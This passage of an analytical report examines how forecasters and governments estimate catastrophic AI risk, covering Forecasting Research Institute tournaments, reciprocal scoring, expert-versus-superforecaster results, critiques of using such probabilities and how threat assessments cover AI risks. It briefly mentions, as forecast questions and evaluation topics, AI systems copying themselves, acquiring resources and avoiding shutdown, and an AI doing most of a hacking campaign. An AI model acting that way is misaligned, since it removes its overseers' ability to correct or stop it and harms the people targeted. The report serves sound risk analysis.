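|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government requires tests | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of an accident with tests | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of an accident without tests | 40% | 10% |

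The tests lower the chance of an accident from 40% to 30% in dangerous years and from 10% to 5% in other years. But 80% of years with tests are dangerous, compared with 20% of years without them. The chance of an accident is therefore 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25% in a year with tests and 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16% in a year without them. An official who compared these two forecasts would wrongly conclude that testing causes accidents.

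To find the effect of the policy itself, a forecaster has to compare years that are alike in every other important way. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to consider but feasible for an AI system. The answer is hard to check because nobody can observe what would have happened under the other policy. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to solve this problem with *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again many times to see the true effect of that decision. A forecaster who fails at this is unlikely to do well with real governments, though success in the game doesn't guarantee success there.

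Forecasts of AI progress are the most troubling case for AI risk work. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did. Bad luck could explain that miss alone, but it is a weaker explanation for repeated misses in the same direction. Some experts, however, dispute that forecasters do worse on AI than on other subjects.

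## Forecasting tournaments on AI catastrophe

Forecasters in IARPA's tournament usually learned within months whether they had been right, but people can score a forecast of human extinction by 2100 only if they survive to the end of the century.

Forecasts of extinction risk also involve unusually small probabilities, with many estimates below 1%. Most of the evidence about good forecasting comes from questions whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Skill at short-range questions also may not carry over to distant ones. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on this.

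### Remedies for slow feedback

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Forecasters can get a definite answer to a question about next year, but the question may have little to do with extinction. The questions that matter most may take decades to settle.

Karger and colleagues' main remedy is *reciprocal scoring*. The organisers split skilled forecasters into separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median answer. If one team's median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 2%, members of the other team score well for guessing close to 2%, and they learn their scores within days. Karger and different colleagues had found that people who forecast one another's answers were often as accurate as people who forecast the events. But that test used questions with known answers. If both teams share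 a mistake about AI, they will score well for repeating it, and Karger and colleagues accept that agreement between teams does not guarantee truth.

They also propose *conditional trees*, which link a distant outcome to events that people will see sooner. In their invented example, the first question is whether AI will score above 70% on a programming test by 2030. If it does, forecasters give a 45% chance of explosive economic growth by 2045. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at 20% with that growth and 8% without it, which makes

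0.45 × 20% + 0.55 × 8% = 13.4%

If AI fails the programming test, the same calculation gives 1.4%. A question about whether the Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series leaves the risk at about 9% either way, so it doesn't help assess AI risk. To compare questions, Karger and colleagues divide the gap between the two branches by the average spread of opinion within them. If forecasters on each branch typically differ by 4 points, the programming question's 12-point gap gives it a score of 12 ÷ 4 = 3, and the baseball question scores 0.

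A question with a large gap is still of little use if the event is very unlikely. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of nuclear extinction, but Karger and colleagues put the chance of such an attack below 1 in 100,000. Forecasters would almost certainly wait years and learn only that it had not happened.

The same proposal includes tournaments on policies, to help officials decide what to do. Forecasters estimate the risk if a policy took effect immediately and the risk without it. Dividing the difference by each policy's cost shows which one reduces risk most for its cost. Without the assumption of immediate adoption, safety tests could seem to cause accidents because governments adopt them in dangerous years. But no one can observe what happens both with and without a policy, so these estimates depend on reciprocal scoring more than any others do.

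Karger and colleagues thought the work would be worthwhile even if it improved forecasts only one to five years ahead, because officials can adjust their policies as new evidence arrives. They did not expect people to forecast accurately decades ahead.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried some of these ideas in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The experts studied subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

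The tournament had four stages. Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third stage the organisers merged expert teams with superforecaster teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for predicting other participants' answers well.

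In the table, a catastrophe means the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in the subject being forecast.

| Median estimate by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2% |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Asteroids and other natural causes lead to extinction | 0.004% | about 0.004% |
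| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

Because the two groups agreed on natural causes, the other gaps cannot be due simply to experts exaggerating every small probability. Both groups could consult a long record of asteroid impacts. *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the groups disagreed only about events that had never happened.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed much less about how quickly AI would improve than about its effects. The experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the superforecasters by 2060. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. According to Karger, people who worried less about AI were more confident that society would regulate dangerous systems or decline to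 use them.

Four months of argument changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when no result would soon embarrass them. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. But this pattern could also arise without bias. Someone who thinks the danger begins when AI surpasses people, and who expects this in the 2040s, would have no reason to give unusual forecasts for 2024.

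The worried participants also overestimated how worried others were. This matters for reciprocal scoring, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who were best at predicting other participants' views gave lower estimates of every risk. People who assume that others think as they do will predict the group's views well only if their own view is common, whether or not it is right, so this result doesn't show that the lower estimates are more accurate.

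The experts were not a representative sample. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most, noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a fraction of the participants. The 3% median is therefore the view of the experts who signed up and stayed, and AI researchers in general might have given a different figure.

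A more basic doubt is that the forecasts may depend on how the question was asked. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of the chance of extinction fell by a factor of about a million when researchers asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement, thought the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, since experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a much weaker effect could still change the experts' 3% to something like 0.03%.

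### Sceptics and worriers in 2023

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The institute calls this an adversarial collaboration because the two sides worked together to find out why they disagreed. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group had 11 experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists.

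A group of sceptics and a group concerned about AI forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics began with a median of 0.10% and the concerned group with 25%. Eight weeks later the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

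Lack of effort is a poor explanation for the stalemate. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

The participants then looked for *cruxes*, questions due to resolve by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between two typical opponents' forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

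That is a small effect for such an alarming discovery. The reason is that the sceptics thought the discovery very unlikely. They gave it a chance of about 1%, and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, they should lower that estimate only to about 0.09% if the discovery never comes:

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% ≈ 0.1%

The sceptics therefore expected to learn almost nothing by 2030, although the finding would make them ten times more worried. An average like 5% is a good measure of how much a question will probably settle, but it understates how much one side would change its mind if that side turned out to be wrong.

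The two sides agreed more about the very long run. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

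Some of this agreement comes from the question, which covers more kinds of harm than the question about 2100 and allows a thousand years for them to occur. The disagreement about timing is still informative. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as the arrival of humans was for large mammals on most continents. Nobody could check either starting point by 2030, and each affects many other beliefs.

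An official who wanted one number from the two groups would find that the method of pooling mattered a great deal. The average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%. Samotsvety (2024), a team of forecasters, sometimes combines its members' judgements with the geometric mean of the odds. The odds here are 0.0012 and 0.25, so the pooled odds are

√(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.017

which is a probability of about 1.7%. Both methods are respectable, and nothing in the disagreement itself favours either. The separate figures for belief and plausibility that Lohn proposes would at least show how much of the gap is ignorance.

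### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament. Four of the 38 concerned AI's performance on tests, and AI did better on all four than most forecasters had expected. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability each group of forecasters assigned to what happened.

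| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups were too cautious, the superforecasters more so. The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. How much this should raise confidence in the experts depends on how independent the outcomes are. All four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and it is safer to treat the combined results as two to four times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'.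 If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give a factor of about 65.

The experts also expected too much from other technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median expert had forecast 0.60 million and the median superforecaster 0.32 million. The experts had again predicted faster change than the superforecasters, but here they were less accurate as a result. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect general optimism about technology as well as knowledge of AI.

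Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the third percentile of the participants.

Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of all their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. These rules are little help with AI catastrophe, because assuming that nothing will change gives a risk of zero whether or not the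 danger is real.

To find out whose long-range estimates deserved more trust, the institute compared participants' accuracy on 38 questions with their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were close to zero for every risk. Only some of the questions were about AI, so the comparison might have missed a weak link, but the results don't support claims that the best forecasters have shown the risk from AI to be small or large.

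The surprising results on AI tests would not necessarily have changed the sceptics' minds about catastrophe either. In the 2023 project, most questions about AI's abilities were weak cruxes. A sceptic could accept that AI had learned mathematics quickly and still think that it would not try to harm people, or that society would stop it.

Other questions in the tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. It will be a clearer test than an exam score, though the result depends partly on how Bostrom uses the term.

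### Estimates in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of forecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In its ninth survey, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%.

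Both groups thought such an event, if it ever happened, had an even chance of happening by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 31% chance by that year for experts and 35% for superforecasters. The causes they mentioned most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. People deliberately using AI as a weapon ranked lower.

The superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts about this kind of harm, whereas in 2022 the experts were more worried about extinction. The comparison is loose because the people and the question were different. But it suggests that superforecasters do not dismiss dangers from AI, though they seem to doubt that a serious accident would lead to human extinction.

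The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Participants answered for two possible futures. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then.

| AI-related catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
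|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

To get a single estimate, someone has to decide how likely each future is. If r is the chance of rapid progress, and nothing between the two futures is possible, the risk by 2100 is roughly

r × 10% + (1 − r) × 2%

Raising the probability of rapid AI progress from 20% to 60% raises the estimated probability of catastrophe from 3.6% to 6.8%. Errors in forecasting the speed of AI progress therefore lead to errors in forecasting catastrophe, and recent errors about speed have mostly been in one direction.

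In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, compared forecasts made since late 2024 with events. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, but that experts had underestimated it too. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026, AI would have an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person three hours. AI reached that level in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one such problem, which its AI agents had found.

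Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on economic output or employment by 2026, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. This gives some support to the sceptics of 2023, who thought that powerful AI would take a long time to change the world. It would be wrong to raise an estimate of the risk of catastrophe in strict proportion to AI's test scores, because that risk also depends on many decisions by companies, governments and users.

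Sentinel, a forecasting group that works on averting or limiting emerging catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'*. If Sentinel is right, the panel's rapid future deserves more weight, although that future also requires AI to match people at physical work, which superhuman software might not do by 2030. A group could expect superhuman AI in 2028 and still think a catastrophe unlikely. But officials who had planned to be ready by 2031 would have about three fewer years to prepare, which could matter more to them than whether the risk by 2100 is 5% or 7%.

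Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe did not obviously rise between 2022 and 2026. Experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100, and those on the 2026 panel gave 10% even if progress was rapid. The lower figure doesn't show that anyone became less worried, because the estimates depend heavily on who answers, and the 2022 group was different and drew heavily on effective altruists.

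The panel also made forecasts that people can check much sooner. Experts expected Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress was slow, and $31 billion if it was rapid. Reported losses for 2025 were nearly $21 billion. The 2026 figure is the kind of early indicator that Karger and colleagues recommended in 2022. It will show whether experts understand at least one way in which AI does harm, though not how likely a catastrophe is.

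### Should governments use these probabilities?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk from AI. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* starts from the democratic principle that a government must justify restrictions on people's freedom to the people it restricts. They argue that an estimate can't serve as that justification unless someone can explain where it came from.

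"AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy" argues that there are only a few ways to justify an estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but AI has never caused an extinction, and comparisons with the industrial revolution or with extinct animals are weak evidence of whether people would lose control of a superintelligent machine. An astronomer can estimate the risk from large asteroids, which are rare, by extrapolating from thousands of small ones and applying physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. The essay concludes that without records or a theory, forecasters are guessing. Even the middle half of AI experts' estimates in the 2022 tournament ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

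Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good track record cannot show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster's average Brier score is worse by only about 0.0000003. If the two forecast different events, luck affects their scores far more than this difference does, and it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better score.

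The problem is less severe than that number suggests. If both forecasters answer the same questions, much of the luck cancels out. On the essay's other assumptions, about 80,000 questions would then be enough, and only some 800 of them would concern events with a chance below 1%. Large exaggerations are easier to catch. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events that really have a chance of one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, and if 1% were right, the chance of that would be

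0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

Researchers could therefore find out who overestimates the probability of rare events in general. They still wouldn't know whether a good record of forecasting coups and volcanic eruptions carries over to AI, so the lack of comparable cases is the more serious objection.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear it are more likely to take up forecasting. Under some scoring rules, the penalty for giving 0% to something that happens is unlimited, so unsure forecasters have an incentive to choose a figure near the top of their range. Now that the 2022 medians are public, anyone rewarded for predicting other forecasters' estimates can start from those medians and give little thought to AI itself.

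They accept some kinds of AI forecasting. They think forecasts of milestones, such as performance on particular tests, are more useful because people can check them and build a track record. They want policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, even if the danger turned out to be negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development and think such restrictions would probably increase the risk.

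Karger argues for publishing the numbers because officials rely on forecasts anyway. Legislators who debate extinction from AI already assume that the risk is large enough to be worth their time, but they seldom say how large. A published estimate gives them a specific figure to dispute. Karger compares such estimates with the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s. The comparison better supports using the estimates to track changes in opinion than to measure the risk, because inflation forecasts, unlike forecasts of extinction, can soon be checked against what happened. Karger concedes that nobody yet knows the best way to get people to estimate very low probabilities, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

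Researchers already use the tournament's forecasts. Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses them to examine whether faster science does more good than harm. Clancy treats them as the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, but cautions that this does not make them correct. A reader who sees only the final result of such a calculation could easily miss that warning.

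A reader's comment beneath the Princeton essay makes a simpler objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse. And if a good policy should help when the risk is negligible, it should also help when the risk is high. The essay answers that those who want to limit freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a defensible political principle, but it doesn't establish how dangerous AI is.

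The results so far support much of the criticism of these forecasts. Months of debate hardly changed anyone's estimate, as one would expect if there was little evidence to persuade them. Forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions did not show whose estimates of catastrophe to trust. The public's answers changed by a factor of a million depending on how the question was worded. An official who quoted 3% or 0.38% as a measurement of the danger would be misusing the figure.

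The claim that the estimates are inflated has less support. Where events have tested forecasts of AI, the forecasters have usually predicted too little progress. This doesn't prove that they underestimate catastrophe, but it is a reason to doubt Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who uses the estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because the superforecasters have been less accurate about AI progress. Milestone forecasts have also been poor. Checking them revealed the error within three years, but being checkable has not yet made them reliable.

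How much the dispute matters depends on the policy. In a world of eight billion people, a measure that cut the risk of extinction by a tenth would save 960,000 lives in expectation on the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, and 160 million on the concerned group's 20%. Either figure would easily justify better security tests or more safety research. One of the sceptics in the 2023 project wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same response. But if the true risk is one in a million, the measure would save 800 lives in expectation, and its cost begins to matter. A long halt to AI development, which would delay new medicines and other benefits, could be justified at 20% but not at 0.12%, and no tournament has come close to settling which estimate is more accurate.

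Governments can make some use of the forecasts without settling the disagreement. The two sides in 2023 agreed that evidence of an AI system copying itself and evading shutdown would make them more worried, although one side thought such evidence would probably never appear. A government could decide now how it would respond if evaluators reported this, and people who think the chance is 1% would have little reason to object to the plan.

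## Whether attention narrowed to hostile states

Forecasts can help officials only with dangers that somebody thought to ask about. Critics say that people with intelligence backgrounds ask mostly about espionage, cyberattacks and rivalry with China. They say this draws attention away from accidents, loss of control, the concentration of power in a few companies, and everyday harms such as a hiring program that unfairly rejects women.

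Intelligence methods could easily narrow attention to hostile states. An analyst with an adversary model starts from an opponent's intent, which leaves no obvious place for harm that nobody intends. Intelligence agencies often look only a year or two ahead, while a company might build up power over decades. American agencies also mainly study foreigners, so they are unlikely to warn that an American company has become too powerful.

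Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, make a stronger complaint in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). Nuclear plant engineers must show that the risk of a dangerous failure is below a limit society accepts. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced such limits with vaguer standards of their own, justifying this with talk of an arms race and speculative existential risks. They fear that armed forces will adopt unreliable AI models as a result. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), written with Meredith Whittaker, they had argued that fear of AI-designed biological and nuclear weapons was crowding out discussion of how armies already use AI for surveillance and targeting.

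When Open Philanthropy funded CSET, it feared instead that national security officials would neglect accidents and emergent effects, so more official work on loss of control would have reassured it. The same work might strengthen Khlaaf and West's complaint, because they count existential risk among the distractions. Their remedy also draws partly on defence practice, since they want AI models in military systems to meet the safety standards that defence engineers already apply to other equipment.

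### Two institutes change their names

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change.

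In June the US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also asked the centre to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries and to look for backdoors in foreign models.

The British change was narrower in some ways than the name suggests. AISI kept working on loss of control. In April 2025 it published tests of whether AI models could copy themselves to other computers, and in July it launched a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Social harms, such as discrimination, became a lower priority. The charge that attention narrowed to hostile states fits the American instructions better, because they mention foreign rivals explicitly and do not mention loss of control.

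Politicians made both changes, which is a reason to doubt that analytic methods caused them. An institute can change its name without changing its work, or the reverse, so the dangers that official documents cover are also worth checking.

### A list of 24 risks

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* provides a list of 24 risks for comparison, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. In a survey using the Delphi method, 272 experts shared and revised their estimates of how likely each harm was to reach each of five levels of severity by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions.

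The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. They expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems to stay ahead), weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. With practical, affordable precautions, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

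These probabilities look too high to take literally. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

The risks overlap heavily, so the experts' answers imply a lower figure. But the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was far less worried. Its median expert's answers implied roughly a 31% chance that by 2035 an AI-driven event would kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

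The gap exists partly because MIT also counted harms such as the collapse of privacy or democratic norms as catastrophes. Averaging may also contribute. If nine experts say 2% and a tenth says 90%, the mean is 10.8%, although nearly everyone thinks the risk is small. Many of the people who wrote the study also took part in it as experts. The study is therefore more useful as a broad list of what specialists worry about than as a measure of how likely each harm is.

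### Which risks the documents cover

In March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published its latest Annual Threat Assessment, an unclassified survey of dangers to the United States. The table compares it with the British assessments and with questions from Foretell, INFER and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, successive versions of one forecasting platform. The British column combines the government's 2023 paper on generative AI with the NCSC's papers of January 2024 and May 2025.

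"Yes" means the document or platform treats the risk as a danger from AI in its own right. "Briefly" means it mentions the risk in passing or covers a closely related subject. An asterisk marks each of the five risks the experts thought most severe.

| Risk | US assessment | British assessments | Forecasting platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | No | Briefly | Briefly |
| Toxic content | No | Briefly | No |
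| Unequal performance across groups | No | No | No |
| Loss of privacy | No | Briefly | Briefly |
| Attacks on AI systems | No | Yes | No |
| False or misleading information* | No | Yes | Briefly |
| Loss of a shared view of reality | No | Yes | No |
| Disinformation and surveillance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks and weapons* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud and scams | No | Yes | No |
| Overreliance on AI | No | Briefly | No |
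| Loss of human agency | Briefly | No | No |
| Power centralisation* | No | Briefly | Briefly |
| Inequality and worse jobs | No | No | No |
| Devaluation of human effort | No | No | Briefly |
| Competitive dynamics* | Briefly | Briefly | Briefly |
| Governance failure | No | Briefly | Briefly |
| Environmental harm | No | No | No |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Briefly | No | No |
| Dangerous capabilities* | Briefly | Yes | Briefly |
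| Unreliable performance | No | Briefly | No |
| Lack of transparency | No | No | No |
| AI welfare and rights | No | No | No |
| Interactions between AI systems | No | No | No |

The American agencies mention 5 of the 24 risks, the British papers 15 and the platforms 10. The platforms' column is based on topic lists and a sample of their 409 questions, so a "No" there is weaker evidence than a "No" in the other columns. Several marks are also debatable. The five American risks fall into four of the study's seven broad categories, so the American assessment looks less narrow when the risks are grouped that way. It looks narrower if only the clear cases are counted, because that leaves one risk out of 24.

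The table's three columns omit six risks. Two of them, environmental harm and inequality, are among the five that the experts thought would stay above 10% even with precautions. This is the best support for the charge that attention narrowed to hostile states, since these two harms have many causes and no adversary behind them.

### What the American assessment emphasises

The American agencies' section on AI has 15 sentences. Seven are about American leadership, rivals or the supply of advanced chips, including a judgement that China aims to replace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030. Two are about keeping AI under human control. The agencies write that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" and that military and intelligence uses of AI need careful engineering to reduce the risk of AI autonomy.

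Competition therefore gets much more space than accidents, but the agencies treat it as something to win. Someone who read only this section might conclude that the main danger from AI was falling behind. MIT's experts worried that a race would lead companies and countries to release unsafe systems. The agencies write that leadership gives the United States a "first-mover advantage" but do not discuss how moving first might reduce safety.

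The agencies say surprisingly little about AI and hackers. The assessment's long sections on cyberattacks and on weapons of mass destruction do not mention AI. However, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, told senators on the day the report came out about a data-extortion operation that had used an AI tool against hospitals, emergency services and others. The published text is therefore an imperfect guide to what the agencies were watching, and their classified assessments may cover far more.

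The agencies also note that armies have used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting, which they call "a significant shift in the nature of modern warfare". They do not discuss what happens when the AI picks the wrong target. This omission fits Khlaaf and West's complaint about present military uses better than the general charge about hostile states, because the harm could come from one's own side.

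### Criminals, terrorists and states in Britain

The British papers cover more kinds of danger. In 2023 officials discussed fraud, attacks on AI systems and the loss of public trust in information, as well as cyberattacks and terrorism. Most of these involve people who mean harm, but many of those people are criminals, so the papers emphasise deliberate threats but don't focus especially on states.

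The NCSC's May 2025 paper covers only the use of AI in cyber intrusion, so it would be unfair to treat its omission of jobs and discrimination as neglect. The 2023 paper was also limited in scope. It was an annex to a longer government paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*, which had separate sections on loss of control and on social harms such as bias and disruption to work. Officials had divided the subject between documents, and the one that drew on intelligence dealt mainly with threats.

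A division like this works only if officials read all the documents. A minister who receives a classified briefing on hackers and a published essay on loss of control may well take the briefing more seriously, regardless of which danger is greater.

### What the forecasting platforms asked

The platforms described the subject largely as a contest between countries. The RAND Forecasting Initiative had a topic called "Competitiveness in AI", on which countries would take the lead in research, software, microelectronics and talent. Its page *Artificial Intelligence* included the question "Will the U.S. advantage in AI grow or diminish?"

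One such question was *How will the U.S. rank in AI skills penetration in 2022?* (2022), which used data on how many LinkedIn members in each country had AI skills. The crowd gave the United States a 57% chance of ranking third, but it ranked fourth or lower. An official might use the result to plan immigration or education policy, but it doesn't show whether AI will hurt anyone.

Even questions about harm could require a hostile state. *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), which the platform posted in December 2025, covered attacks on critical infrastructure in the G20 countries before July 2026. The rules excluded attacks that investigators attributed only to criminals or activists, so a gang's use of AI to shut down hospitals across Germany would not have counted. The crowd's final forecast was 4%, and no qualifying attack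 happened.

An official could easily misread that 4% as the chance of a serious AI-enabled attack of any kind. Suppose there was a 20% chance of such an attack, states were behind half of them, and investigators could publicly name the state in time in 40% of those cases. The chance of a "yes" would then be

0.20 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 4%

These inputs are invented, but they show how a low forecast on a narrow question can hide a much larger danger.

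The platforms also asked about subjects other than rivals. Foretell's forecasters predicted how often American companies' press releases about AI would mention ethics and how many news articles about facial recognition would be negative. Foretell also had a scenario in which technology companies threatened democracy, with questions on how much money start-ups would raise and how much the government would spend on surveillance-related AI grants. Another question was whether the government would bring an antitrust case against Apple, Amazon or Facebook. INFER later asked whether social media companies would label posts that AI might have written, and whether a song with AI-generated vocals would pass 10 million streams on Spotify.

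The RAND platform also included a question about disaster that did not name an enemy. The question, listed in *Forecasted Questions*, was about the chance that human bioengineering would cause a major outbreak of disease in people, animals or plants before 2030. Both a laboratory leak and an attack would count. The crowd's estimate in late 2025 was 7%. The question does not mention AI, but questions about AI risks could also be worded to cover both accidents and attacks.

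### How much a short horizon explains

The American agencies say their assessment focuses on the most direct and serious threats, primarily over the next year. This could explain why they left out a gradual loss of human control or a slow concentration of wealth. The limit is sensible because officials use the document to set priorities, and a list of every possible danger of the century would not help them do that.

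But the agencies do not apply the limit strictly. They discuss a quantum computer powerful enough to break common encryption, which nobody has built, and admit the timing is unclear. They also project how many missiles could reach the United States in 2035. The document's introduction allows for threats where attention now may help prevent greater ones later. Loss of control could have qualified under that rule, especially as Anthropic had published evidence in 2025 of an AI model doing most of the work in a hacking campaign.

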